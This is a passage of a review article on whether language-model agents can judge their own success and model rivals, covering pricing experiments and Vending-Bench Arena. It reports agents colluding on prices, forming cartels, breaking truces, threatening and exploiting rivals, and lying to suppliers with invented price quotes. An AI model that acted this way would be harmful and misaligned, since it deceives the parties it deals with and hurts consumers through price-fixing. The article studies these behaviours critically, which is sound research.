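Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model knows what it would say. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To change its answer on purpose, it has to work out what it said the first time. As a control, Ackerman told models that the answer had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but at best half as much as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the other explanations Ackerman tested, such as random guessing, could account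 for the result on both sets of questions used for these checks.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical that models can observe their own internal states. They argue that a test of introspection must require privileged access, meaning information about the model's internal state that nobody could get from the input alone. They re-examined several published tests that seemed to show introspection.

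In one test, experimenters sorted sentences into two groups by the activity they caused inside a model. The model saw some labelled examples and had to predict the labels of new sentences. It did well, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the words did as well or better. In another test, on how models handle text that contradicts a fact they know, such a classifier was right 57% of the time, against 48% for Gemma 3 27B itself. The models could have passed both tests by noticing patterns in the text, so the results don't show that they can observe their own activity.

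A third test was harder to explain in this way, because experimenters altered the models' internal activity directly and asked whether they detected anything, and some did. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the internal activity alone and used the prompt to make the models fixate on a topic. The models often reported internal tampering in these trials too, so they may have detected something odd without identifying its source.

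Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but accept that models might still have it. They did not re-test Ackerman's games. Ackerman did control for surface features, but such controls can only cover features that somebody thought to measure. A stronger check would be to train a classifier to predict the model's errors from the question text, then test whether the model's own choices help predict those errors beyond what the classifier can.

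### What a bidder needs to know

To price a job in a market, an agent needs to know its chance of success with the tools it will have, and the cost of trying. This does not require introspection in the strict sense. An agent that fails 70% of its database jobs can learn from its record that it should avoid them, and an outside observer could learn the same. The agent does not need to recognise its own writing or know what it would have answered last week.

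The client also needs the agent's estimate to distinguish the jobs it can do from those it can't. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model. Suppose a job is worth $10. A cheap agent costs $1 to run and succeeds half the time, and an expensive one costs $3 and succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the first. If the client always uses the expensive agent, it gains $5 on average (0.8 × 10 − 3). Running both at once also gains $5. But if each agent knows in advance whether it can do the job and bids only when it can, the client can use the cheap agent when possible and otherwise the expensive one. The average gain is then $7.30, because no money is spent on attempts that would fail or on duplicate work.

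Agents do not need to be certain for this to work, but their estimates must give the client new information. If an agent judges that a task looks hard from the job description alone, that helps the agent avoid a loss, but the bid adds little for the client, who could have read the same description. Private information can come from the agent's experience with similar jobs or knowledge of its own tools, as well as from introspection.

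Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether current models have such information by asking six of them to forecast their success and token use on 93 software tasks. They calculated the lowest price at which each model should take each task, given its forecast and a $2 penalty for failure. A model won the task if this price was below a randomly chosen limit between $0 and $1.

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Share of auctions won |
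|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% |

Small differences in ability led to huge differences in how much work the models won. With these penalties, a model that estimates its chance of success at below two thirds has to bid more than $1 even if its tokens are free, so it can never win. This shut GPT-5.2 out of nearly every auction, although its true success rate would have justified a bid of about 48 cents plus the cost of tokens. The models also badly underestimated token costs. Gemini expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

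Five of the six models were underconfident here, which seems to contradict the other studies. One reason is that these tasks were easier. Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 93% on these tasks and succeeded 81% of the time. Before starting the harder tasks used by Kaddour and colleagues, it gave an average estimate of 99%, but succeeded 22% of the time. Its confidence barely changed with difficulty, so how overconfident it looked depended on the tasks.

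Another reason is that the prompt described the task but not the tools the model would have. On 50 of these tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37 when it could run tests and revise its work, and 24 in a simpler set-up where it had two attempts to submit a patch without testing it. The model's success rate depends on its scaffold, so an agent has to take its scaffold into account when it assesses itself.

Fradkin and Krishnan also tested feedback by giving each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate, its usual confidence and how far it underestimated its token use. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the true rate of 79.0%, and calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than predicting the average success rate every time, and profits in the simulated auctions hardly changed.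 In the contract experiment, feedback greatly changed how much work some models accepted but did little to help them tell good jobs from bad. In both experiments, feedback mostly corrected the general level of confidence. Further training can reduce calibration error more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), it fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, though even the trained agent had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

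An overconfident agent can also hurt its rivals by winning jobs they would have done better. When Fradkin and Krishnan let the six models compete for 50 tasks, the models solved 23 in one run, against 27 when another model assigned the work. Fradkin and Krishnan mainly blame Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and frequently failed. An earlier run of the market had solved 29 tasks, so the results are too noisy to show whether the market or central assignment works better. Still, this kind of crowding-out is to be expected when agents win work because of inflated forecasts.

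The organiser of a market can correct some of this. *Agora* (2026) describes an auction that adjusts each agent's stated confidence for calibration before weighing it against cost and speed. This stops an agent from winning just because it always says 95%. It cannot help much in predicting which jobs that agent will fail, because all its jobs get the same adjusted confidence.

AI-Work also provides agents with part of their self-assessment. Chiu and colleagues show each agent ratings that work much like the summary of past results in MarketBench, and an agent that wins nothing in a round may also receive feedback on the skill it most wanted to sell. Interpreting these signals well is useful, but easier than forecasting success from a job description alone. However, a lost bid is harder to learn from than a failed coding contract, because the agent may have lost only on price.

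## Rival modelling when agents see only prices and outcomes

An agent that loses a sale on price needs to know what its rivals charged and what they are likely to charge next. In most pricing experiments, agents cannot talk to each other, so they cannot make explicit deals, and they learn about rivals only from prices, sales and profits.

### Reacting, predicting and anticipating

Suppose two firms sell similar products to about 100 customers a period, and each unit costs $1 to make. If both charge $1.47, each earns $22.30 a period, and neither can earn more by changing only its own price. This makes $1.47 the Nash equilibrium price, which economists use as the competitive benchmark. If both charge $1.93, the fully collusive price, each earns $33.70, which maximizes their combined profit. Tacit collusion means holding prices above the competitive level without an agreement. These figures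 follow from a market that Fish and colleagues and Bichler and colleagues both use.

A firm can simply react to its rival's last price. If the rival charged $1.93, the most profitable reply is about $1.66, which earns $41.20 as long as the rival doesn't change its price.

The agent can also predict the rival's next price. If it has noticed that the rival drops its price to $1.60 every third period, and the next drop is due, it should charge about $1.53 instead.

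Finally, the firm can anticipate how the rival will respond to its price. Suppose it expects a cut from $1.93 to $1.66 to make the rival drop to $1.47 for good. The cut would gain the firm $7.50 once and lose it $11.40 in every later period, so it should stay at $1.93.

A firm that anticipates how its rival will respond has a good reason to keep its price high, while one that only reacts to or predicts its rival's price mostly has reason to undercut. But a high price such as $1.93 is weak evidence that an agent has a model of its rival, because the agent might be copying the rival's last price or might never have tried another price.

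### Early tests of prediction

Zhao and colleagues' *CompeteAI*, first posted in 2023, was an early simulation of language-model agents competing for customers, with rival restaurants in a virtual town. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, count it among studies that cover narrow markets and lack an explicit human benchmark.

A guessing game measures prediction more directly. Each player picks a number between 0 and some maximum, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the maximum is 100, a level-0 player, who gives no thought to the others, might pick 50. A level-1 player expects the others to pick 50 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects them to pick 33 and picks 22. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0.

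Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, placed nine models between levels 0 and 1, lower than people in earlier experiments. When the models repeated the game for six periods and saw recent results, most moved towards 0.

That movement doesn't require prediction, because an agent that always picks two thirds of the last average will also approach 0. A low level of reasoning isn't always a mistake, either. Against players who pick 50, the winning choice is close to 33, and a player who reasons all the way to 0 loses. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so we shouldn't assume these levels apply to 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mainly from pricing.

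### High prices where undercutting pays

Bichler and colleagues ran most of their experiments in a harsher market than the one above. Two firms sell identical goods, and all 1,000 customers buy from the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each unit costs the firm €2, and no customer will pay more than €7.20.

If both firms charge €7.20, each earns €2,600 a period. A firm that drops to €6.94 takes the whole market and earns €4,940. With prices in steps of 26 cents, undercutting raises a firm's profit until both firms charge €2.52, where half the market at a margin of 52 cents earns as much as the whole market at a margin of 26 cents. The Nash prices are therefore €2.52, €2.26 and €2.00.

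The agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the experimenters varied what the agents saw and how they set prices. In one design, the agent chose a price every period after seeing the last 100 periods in full, including the rival's prices. In another, the agent saw only a summary of how each of its own prices had performed. Every 25 periods, it assigned a probability to each possible price, and the simulator drew its prices from those probabilities until the next decision. Neither prompt included instructions to coordinate or to think about how a rival would respond.

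Both designs used the same underlying model. When two agents of the first design competed, the average market price was €6.44, and the firms kept 85% of the gains from trade. With two agents of the second design, the average price was €2.26, and the firms kept 5%.

Bichler and colleagues ran all 28 possible pairings of seven standard learning algorithms in this market for 10 million periods, and 25 finished at the low Nash prices. This suggests that the market alone doesn't explain the high prices. However, the runs with the first kind of language-model agent lasted only 300 periods, so they can't show whether its prices would have stayed high for 10 million.

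A newer model also kept prices high, though not always steadily. Two agents of the first design, running on GPT-5.6 Terra with reasoning switched on, alternated between restoring a high price and undercutting it. The market price averaged €5.90 over the last 100 periods. This experiment was run only once, as was every experiment that mixed designs or added firms.

### Playing against simple rules

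The clearest signs of anticipation come from games against opponents that follow a fixed rule. One such opponent always set its price one step below the agent's last price. An agent that only reacted would keep undercutting, and both prices would fall to the minimum.

The agent instead returned to €7.20 every five periods. It made no sales in those periods, but the rule then posted €6.94, and the agent could take the whole market at €6.68. It kept lowering its price ahead of the rule until the next reset. Over 86 periods, it had the lower price 78% of the time and earned 84% of the profit. At each reset, the agent gave up a sale to raise the rival's next price, as it would if it anticipated the rival's response.

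Another rule raised its price by one step after making a sale and lowered it after making none. From the third period on, the agent matched the rule's price. A tie gave both firms sales, so the rule kept raising its price and the agent followed. Both prices reached €7.20 in period 21 and stayed there. Copying the rival's price one step at a time would produce the same path, so the agent need not have worked out the rule.

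The agent did worse against algorithms that could use the agent's price to work out what every other price would have earned them. One of them stayed a step or two below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. The agent tried to hold a high price for about 200 periods before giving up. Against another, it moved to €7.20 and held that price for 45 periods, but the rival did not follow. With a good model of either opponent, the agent would have recognised much sooner that its rival was not going to cooperate.

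The agent could exploit a simple, predictable rival, but it was slow to notice when a more capable one was exploiting it. These were single runs, so they show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

### Talk of rivals depends on the input

Bichler and colleagues also counted how often agents wrote about their rivals in the notes they made after each decision to use in the next one. They searched these notes for phrases about competitors' responses, price wars, undercutting, signalling and keeping prices high. They then changed what agents saw in the market from the worked example, one or two features at a time, and kept the model and the wording of the goal the same.

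| What agents saw | What they chose | Average price | Joint profit per period | Notes that refer to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, rival's prices shown | One price | $1.91 | $67.40 | 98% |
| Full history, rival's prices shown | Probabilities | $1.94 | $66.70 | 96% |
| Summary, rival's prices shown | One price | $1.71 | $59.40 | 82% |
| Full history, rival's prices hidden | One price | $1.73 | $59.40 | 45% |
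| Summary, rival's prices hidden | One price from a list | $1.63 | $55.50 | 6% |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden | Probabilities | $1.59 | $52.50 | 3% |

For comparison, two firms that both charge the Nash price earn $44.60 together. Agents referred to rivals in 96 to 99% of their notes when they had a full history and could see rival prices, regardless of how they set their own prices, but in only 3 to 6% when they had a summary and rival prices were hidden.

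The form of the history mattered more than its length. Agents that saw only the last five periods in full still charged prices close to the collusive level. The summary listed average results for each price but not the order of events, which makes it hard to learn how a rival responds. An agent could see that $1.80 had earned less than $1.90, but not that its rival had cut prices just after the agent did.

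How often agents wrote about rivals did not reliably predict their prices. Agents with a summary and visible rival prices wrote about rivals nearly twice as often as agents with a full history and hidden rival prices, but the two groups charged almost the same on average. Prices also varied a lot across the runs with hidden rival prices, from about $1.59 to $1.89.

The count also combines reactions to a rival ("match the competitor's price") with predictions of its response ("the competitor will match our price"). It includes plans to capture the whole market too, which an agent could make without ever considering what its rival might do. The researchers checked 66 matches by hand and judged 58 to be correct, but they checked only the topic, not the depth of reasoning.

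The agents' rival modelling was spontaneous only in the sense that nobody instructed them to write about rivals. They saw the rival's prices every period, and when the experimenters hid those prices and summarised the rest of the data, the agents hardly mentioned rivals. Even then, the agents knew they had rivals, because every prompt told them not to communicate with competitors.

Their silence about rivals may have been reasonable. In this market, a drop in sales might come from the rival's price or the agent's own, and an agent that knows little about its rival may do better to focus on which of its own prices work. In the market for identical goods, a lost sale means that the rival was cheaper. Agents there mentioned rivals in 34% of their notes even when they had a summary and no rival prices, mostly to infer that an unseen competitor had undercut them.

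The model could therefore reason about rivals, but whether agents did so depended on the data they received. If AI-Work left out its table of top earners and its list of recent winners, the same model might reason much less about rivals there too.

### Do prices depend on how the rival behaves?

High prices might come from caution, a preference for fair outcomes, or imitation of business advice in the training text. None of these requires a model of the opponent. If one of them explains the prices, agents should keep their prices high whatever their rival does.

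In the market from the worked example, Bichler and colleagues paired the agent that saw full histories with a rival whose price stayed fixed at about $1.94. The agent charged about $1.67 on average, which is almost exactly the most profitable reply, whereas a cautious or fair-minded agent would have stayed near $1.94. When the rival instead always priced 3 cents below the agent's last price, a cut would have brought the rival down too, and the agent stayed at about $1.94.

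This is good evidence against a fixed habit of charging high prices, though it comes from only two or three runs per rival. It is weaker evidence for anticipation. An agent that tried several prices for a few periods each and kept the most profitable one would settle on much the same prices as the LLM agent did against each rival, without working out why they were profitable.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, made a similar comparison in markets where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Higher total output lowers the market price, so firms collude by holding back output. Agents also decided how much to invest in cutting their costs. They saw the results of their past decisions and the market's total output, but not the formulas behind them.

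Language-model agents made close to optimal decisions against an opponent that always played its Nash strategy and against one that always chose the best reply to recent results. Against each other, they produced too little, and prices rose well above the Nash level. The peak price is unclear because the abstract gives it as up to 200% above the Nash price (three times that price), while the list of findings gives it as up to 200% of the Nash price (twice that price).

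Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the low output can't be a failure to optimise, because the same agents did well against other opponents and made close to optimal investment decisions. The comparison between opponents is persuasive, but the investment argument is weaker. The best investment was also the largest allowed, so an agent could get it right by always investing the maximum. In markets with several firms, small firms produced about as much as in the Nash equilibrium or more, while medium and large firms produced less, so the agents were not just following a general rule to produce less.

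### How strong is the threat of retaliation?

If agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, we would expect them to retaliate too. Fish and colleagues measured this in runs with GPT-4 by estimating how closely an agent's price followed its own and its rival's prices from the previous period. When the rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own the next period by about 1 cent under the prompt that led to higher prices, and by about a fifth of a cent under the other prompt. The effects then faded over several periods.

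Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The responses are in the right direction, but on average the punishment is too small to deter price cuts. If a firm in the worked example cut its price from $1.93 to $1.66 and kept it there, its rival would eventually drop to about $1.88 under the stronger of these responses. The firm would still earn about $39 a period, compared with $33.70 if it hadn't cut its price. Large cuts may provoke a much stronger response than these averages imply. The estimates could miss this because they come from the prices that agents actually set, and agents that fear a price war rarely make large cuts. Still, the measured responses don't explain why undercutting was so rare.

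Fear of retaliation can keep prices high even if the fear is mistaken. Fish and colleagues inserted plans into agents' notes and showed that reading about price wars makes agents raise their prices. Of the 239 sentences in which agents mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But an agent can avoid price wars because it has studied its particular rival, or because business writing usually treats them as a bad idea.

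### The influence of wording

The prompts provide some support for the second explanation. Both of Fish and colleagues' prompts asked for the highest possible long-run profit. The first added that agents should avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Agents given the second prompt charged substantially less. The reminder about lower prices gave them no new information about the market, since agents given the first prompt already knew this when asked. The general pattern of prices above the Nash level also held with GPT-5.2, so it is not confined to older models.

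*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt told agents to avoid tacit collusion but not how. Pairs of agents that valued future profits ended up charging about 29% less than the Nash price. An agent that understood its market and stopped colluding would have charged the Nash price. These agents seem to have imitated fierce competition and given up profit they could have kept without colluding.

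Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars. They suggest that models may even have learned collusive pricing from publicly available writing on antitrust, including papers like theirs. An agent that learned this way could still be modelling its rivals, just as a person can learn from a textbook that price cuts invite retaliation and then apply the lesson sensibly. If it is modelling them, it should drop the lesson when it doesn't fit the rival it faces. The agent did so against the rival with a fixed price, but took 200 periods against the algorithm that kept undercutting it.

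Tran and Yu removed the rival from their trading market, which is another way to find out how much of an agent's behaviour is habit.

### Fairness and the last round

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) make fairness central to their explanation. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games, including a simple version of the quantity game. In that game, each agent earns 25 if both produce 5 units, the Nash quantity, and about 28 if both produce 3.75. An agent that produces 5.6 while the other stays at 3.75 earns almost 32.

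In one run, both agents began with an output of 5. The first cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75 before the second followed, and by round 5 both were producing 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce in round 6, the other went back to 5. It returned to 3.75 in the next round, when they made its opponent cut output sharply.

Agents often appealed to fairness when explaining their moves. When they couldn't see how much a rival valued the good, they assumed it was as much as they did. In games with more than two agents, they cooperated if they could see what each of the others did, but acted erratically if they saw only the total. The total contains everything an agent needs to calculate its own profit, so Yao and colleagues conclude that a concern for fairness is built into the models. The agents may also have acted erratically because they couldn't tell from the total who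 had cooperated and who had cheated, and so couldn't model or punish any particular rival.

The end of the game is a better test, because an agent that cooperates only for future profits should stop sharing in the last round, while one that cares about fairness has no reason to. Gemini began to produce more in round 9, and in the last round it chose the quantity that maximised its own profit. It also abruptly dropped equal treatment when the two agents' values for the good differed too much. Fairness may therefore not be the main reason the agents cooperate, even though they talk about cooperation in those terms.

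Yao and colleagues fit a formula that explains agents' choices partly by the weight they give to others' profits and to equality, and these weights can change each round. But they infer both weights from a single move, so the formula can fit almost any behaviour and adds little evidence.

The agents' behaviour also depended largely on the prompts. When Yao and colleagues told agents to consider only the current round, play settled at the Nash equilibrium. When they asked for the highest total profit over all rounds, agents recognised that the game was repeated but changed their choices slowly, which looks more like caution than anticipation, and the result depended on where they started. In their example prompt for cooperation, they explained how both sides would gain from lower bids, suggested signalling willingness to cooperate, and told the agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish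 one that exploited it. Retaliation under such a prompt shows that the agent can carry out a strategy it is given, but doesn't show that it would devise one itself.

### When agents miss the competitive price anyway

Calling a price collusive assumes that agents would otherwise have found the competitive one. Struski and colleagues tested this assumption by repeating a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with language models in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded a single good over five rounds. Each trader knew only its own limit, which was the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. The limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. In theory, six units should trade each round at a price of $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this price within a few rounds.

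The models did not. By round 5, the average price was $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, $1.82 with GPT-5.4 and $2.13 with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Prices were also much more scattered than in Smith's experiment. GPT-5.4's markets averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades a round, and in the final round they achieved 67% of the possible gains from trade. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern and achieved 91%.

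Most of the time, agents improved on the best existing offer by one cent. GPT-5.4 agents usually continued until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, and rounds often ended before profitable trades could happen. An agent that predicted its rivals' next moves would have noticed that they were also moving by a cent at a time, and that it could trade at once by accepting a slightly worse price. The prompt mentioned a limit on the number of orders but did not specify it, which made the risk of waiting harder to judge.

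GPT-5.4 agents also reacted to opening offers in a way that risked giving away all their own profit. If a seller moved first, the first buyer to respond nearly always bid the most it could afford, and sellers responding to a buyer's opening bid likewise asked for the least they could accept.

Struski and colleagues warn that researchers have treated high prices and one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion, even though agents may produce both without colluding. Their 22-trader market was very different from a market with two sellers, so its results don't show that the high prices in the pricing studies were mistakes. But the results do mean that a price above the Nash level needs to be compared with how the same agent behaves against a different kind of rival. Bichler and colleagues' fixed-price opponent allows this comparison, as do the Nash and best-reply opponents in the quantity game.

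## Rival modelling when agents can negotiate

Agents that can write to each other can influence what their rivals expect. An agent might promise to keep its price at $2.15, then break the promise and profit because its rival believed it. Doing this on purpose requires some idea of what the rival believes and will do next, so a broken promise can be better evidence of rival modelling than a high price. Most of the published examples come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the AI-testing company Andon Labs.

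### What agents in the Arena know

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-agent version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

The basic system prompt tells the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and that only the final balance counts. The online notes *Andon Labs*, on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, quote the Arena prompt on rivals. The prompt tells agents that they are competing against others at the same location, and that after a year only the most profitable will continue and the rest will be shut down. Commentators on earlier rounds also quoted an instruction to "do whatever it takes"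 to maximise the balance.

This prompt counts as a baseline because it doesn't advise agents to study their rivals, make deals or deceive anyone. But it draws attention to rivals and gives agents a strong reason to beat them. It also sets two goals that can conflict. A cartel that adds $1,000 to every agent's balance helps with the first goal but leaves the ranking unchanged. To rise in the ranking, an agent has to do better than the others, for example by breaking the deal.

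### The July 2026 price floor

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. According to *Claude Opus 5 Became "Ruthless" Running a Vending Machine* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the agents wrote under human names. They knew that the others were AI models but not which model was behind which name. They could complain to a management address, which always sent the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

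All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

In Syzov's version, Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus emailed Sol and accused it of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol because the move was competitive, not fraudulent. Opus then matched the price of $2.14. Sol complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus, although Sol had posted that price first.

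The cut was attractive because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). As a made-up example, suppose the three machines sell 30 bottles a day between them. If all charge $2.15, each sells 10 and earns $6.50. If Sol charges $2.14 while the others keep to the deal, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20. If both rivals match the cut the next day, each machine earns $6.40, so Sol has gained $12.70 on the first day and loses only 10 cents a day afterwards. But if the cut starts a price war that ends at $1.60, each machine earns $1 a day, and Sol loses more than it gained within three days at that price.

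The cut to $2.14 was so profitable because Sol had talked both rivals into charging $2.15. If Sol planned the cut from the start, it predicted that they would agree and keep their word, at least for a day. However, Sol may have made the offer sincerely and only then noticed that it could undercut them. One-cent cuts are also a common habit. The agents in Struski and colleagues' auction had no agreement to betray, but they usually improved on the best offer by one cent.

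One way to distinguish a planned betrayal from an opportunistic one could be to tell the agents in advance that any agreed price will be locked for a month. An agent that wants the price floor for its own sake should be more eager to propose it, while one that wants to undercut it should lose interest.

### Broken truces and a misplaced balance

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. The Japanese outlet TechFeed describes a case in which Opus abandoned a deal with Kimi and did not tell Kimi for a week, during which Kimi faced low prices from both rivals.

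If Opus kept quiet so that Kimi would go on honouring the deal, it was exploiting a belief of Kimi's that it knew was false. But an agent that had forgotten the deal would also have kept quiet. A year of the single-agent version takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and agents have to compress their history when it no longer fits in their context, so they can easily lose the record of a truce.

In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. A broken truce should meet the same test before anyone treats it as a betrayal.

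The totals are also hard to compare without knowing how many truces each agent made. An agent that makes 20 deals and breaks 11 is more reliable than one that makes two and breaks both. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, so it had many opportunities to break a deal. The 11 cases may not be independent either, since two agents that repeatedly make and break the same deal can produce several cases in one game.

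Some press reports also got the result wrong. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) states that Opus 5 won the competition with a record $11,182, and TechRepublic also presents this as a competitive result. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, $11,182 is Opus 5's average balance in the single-agent test, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619. Sol won the Arena, as TechRepublic itself mentions when it compares refunds. Opus lost despite breaking the most truces and saving the most on refunds. It paid its customers $8.54 over the six games, while Sol paid $655.

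### Willingness to collude varies between models

Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May, wrote shrewdly about its rivals but still misjudged them. After agreeing to one price deal, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and threatened rivals who charged less than the agreed price. In one message, it warned that it and an ally had much larger reserves than a third firm, which "would bleed out first" in a price war.

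Yet in the same tests, Opus 4.8 charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, calling this "premium positioning". An agent with even a simple model of the market would have noticed that customers were going to the cheaper machine next door. Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

In June, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that only Fable 5 initiated price collusion, and that it finished behind both other models. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude. GPT-5.5 never did, although it had taken part in cartels in an earlier round.

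Andon Labs then compared the two Claude models in its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten, so the difference is at most weak evidence that Fable 5 is more likely to form them.

Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Writing more gave it more chances to suggest a deal, but volume cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double. These figures imply that Fable 5 sent roughly 12 times as many emails about coordination, or more, but formed about twice as many cartels. Much of its effort to influence rivals apparently achieved little.

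Three newer models played four games in September. GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. None of the models colluded. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it, two months after Opus 5 had colluded in every game.

Opus 5.5 must have recognised the opportunity to collude in order to reject it. The number of cartels a model forms therefore reflects its willingness to collude more than its ability to understand rivals, and a model that never forms one may still understand its rivals well. Winning isn't a clear sign of rival modelling either. GPT-6 Sol also earned the most of the three when each ran a machine alone, so it may have won the Arena by being better at ordinary business.

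### Price-fixing in an auction

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simpler market, in which three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded for eight rounds. Each had a private value for the good. The prompt set the goal of maximising total profit and described the agent's role as purely that of an execution algorithm. Agents could send private messages to any trader who accepted them, or stay silent by sending an empty one. The prompt did not suggest any use for the messages.

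Models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels. In one message, a seller proposed that in the next round all sellers ask for 63, which it took to be the buyers' highest bid, and that nobody undercut that price.

That seller had worked out what buyers would pay and saw that undercutting would wreck the plan. But almost any textbook account of a cartel covers the same points, so a model could write this message without having learned anything about its rivals. A message channel with no stated purpose is also a hint to collude, since competing sellers have little else to discuss.

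The last round would be more informative, as it was in Yao and colleagues' quantity game. A seller that understands its rivals should undercut them in round eight, while one following a standard cartel script would keep asking for 63.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) varied whether sellers could communicate. Sellers were more inclined to collude when they could communicate directly. This supports the view that communication helps to cause the cartels, but sellers could use it to coordinate on a price without predicting what any particular rival would do.

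### Tactics that depend on a particular rival

Agreeing to a deal and then breaking it is also a familiar story, so an agent that betrays a rival could be repeating a pattern it has learned. A tactic that depends on facts about a particular rival is harder to explain that way. In February, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had steered its Arena competitors towards expensive suppliers and sold goods at a markup to rivals who were desperate for stock. The steering works only if the rival doesn't know the supplier is expensive, and the markup works only if the rival has run short.

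Later Claude models went further. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. Fable 5 planned to put a rival in the same position. It also noted that a competitor called Owen was short of cash and decided to get as much as it could out of his desperation. Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to and, according to TechFeed, offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

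To use this kind of pressure well, an agent has to estimate what its rival would do without the deal. Suppose a rival buys cola from Opus at $1.20 a can and could get it elsewhere for $1.50. Opus can demand concessions worth up to 30 cents a can before the rival does better by leaving. If an experimenter cut the other supplier's price to $1.25, an agent that models its rival's options should demand much less, while one that has only learned that wholesalers can pressure their customers would demand as much as before.

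Several Claude models used supply as leverage, which gives some reason for caution because they may share a tendency, acquired in training, to look for this tactic. Each may instead have worked it out from the state of its own game. Even with such a tendency, an agent has to recognise which rival is vulnerable, as Fable 5 did with Owen.

The models also deceived suppliers, and these cases show more clearly what an agent thinks the other side knows. In a single-agent run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices.

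A false quote works only if it is low enough to be worth matching, high enough to be believable, and impossible for the supplier to check. Opus 5.5 chose figures that met these conditions. Inventing a rival offer is a well-known bargaining trick, so the model may not have come up with the idea itself. Its success still shows that it can exploit what another party doesn't know, which an agent also needs to do to deceive a competitor.

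All these examples were selected from a large amount of text. If Arena runs are as long as single-agent runs, six games with three agents produce at least 54,000 messages. Even an agent that rarely thinks about its rivals might write a few striking passages in that many. The excerpts can therefore show that a model is able to use a tactic, but not how often it does so or how often it misjudges a rival.

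### Profit instructions and simulated victims

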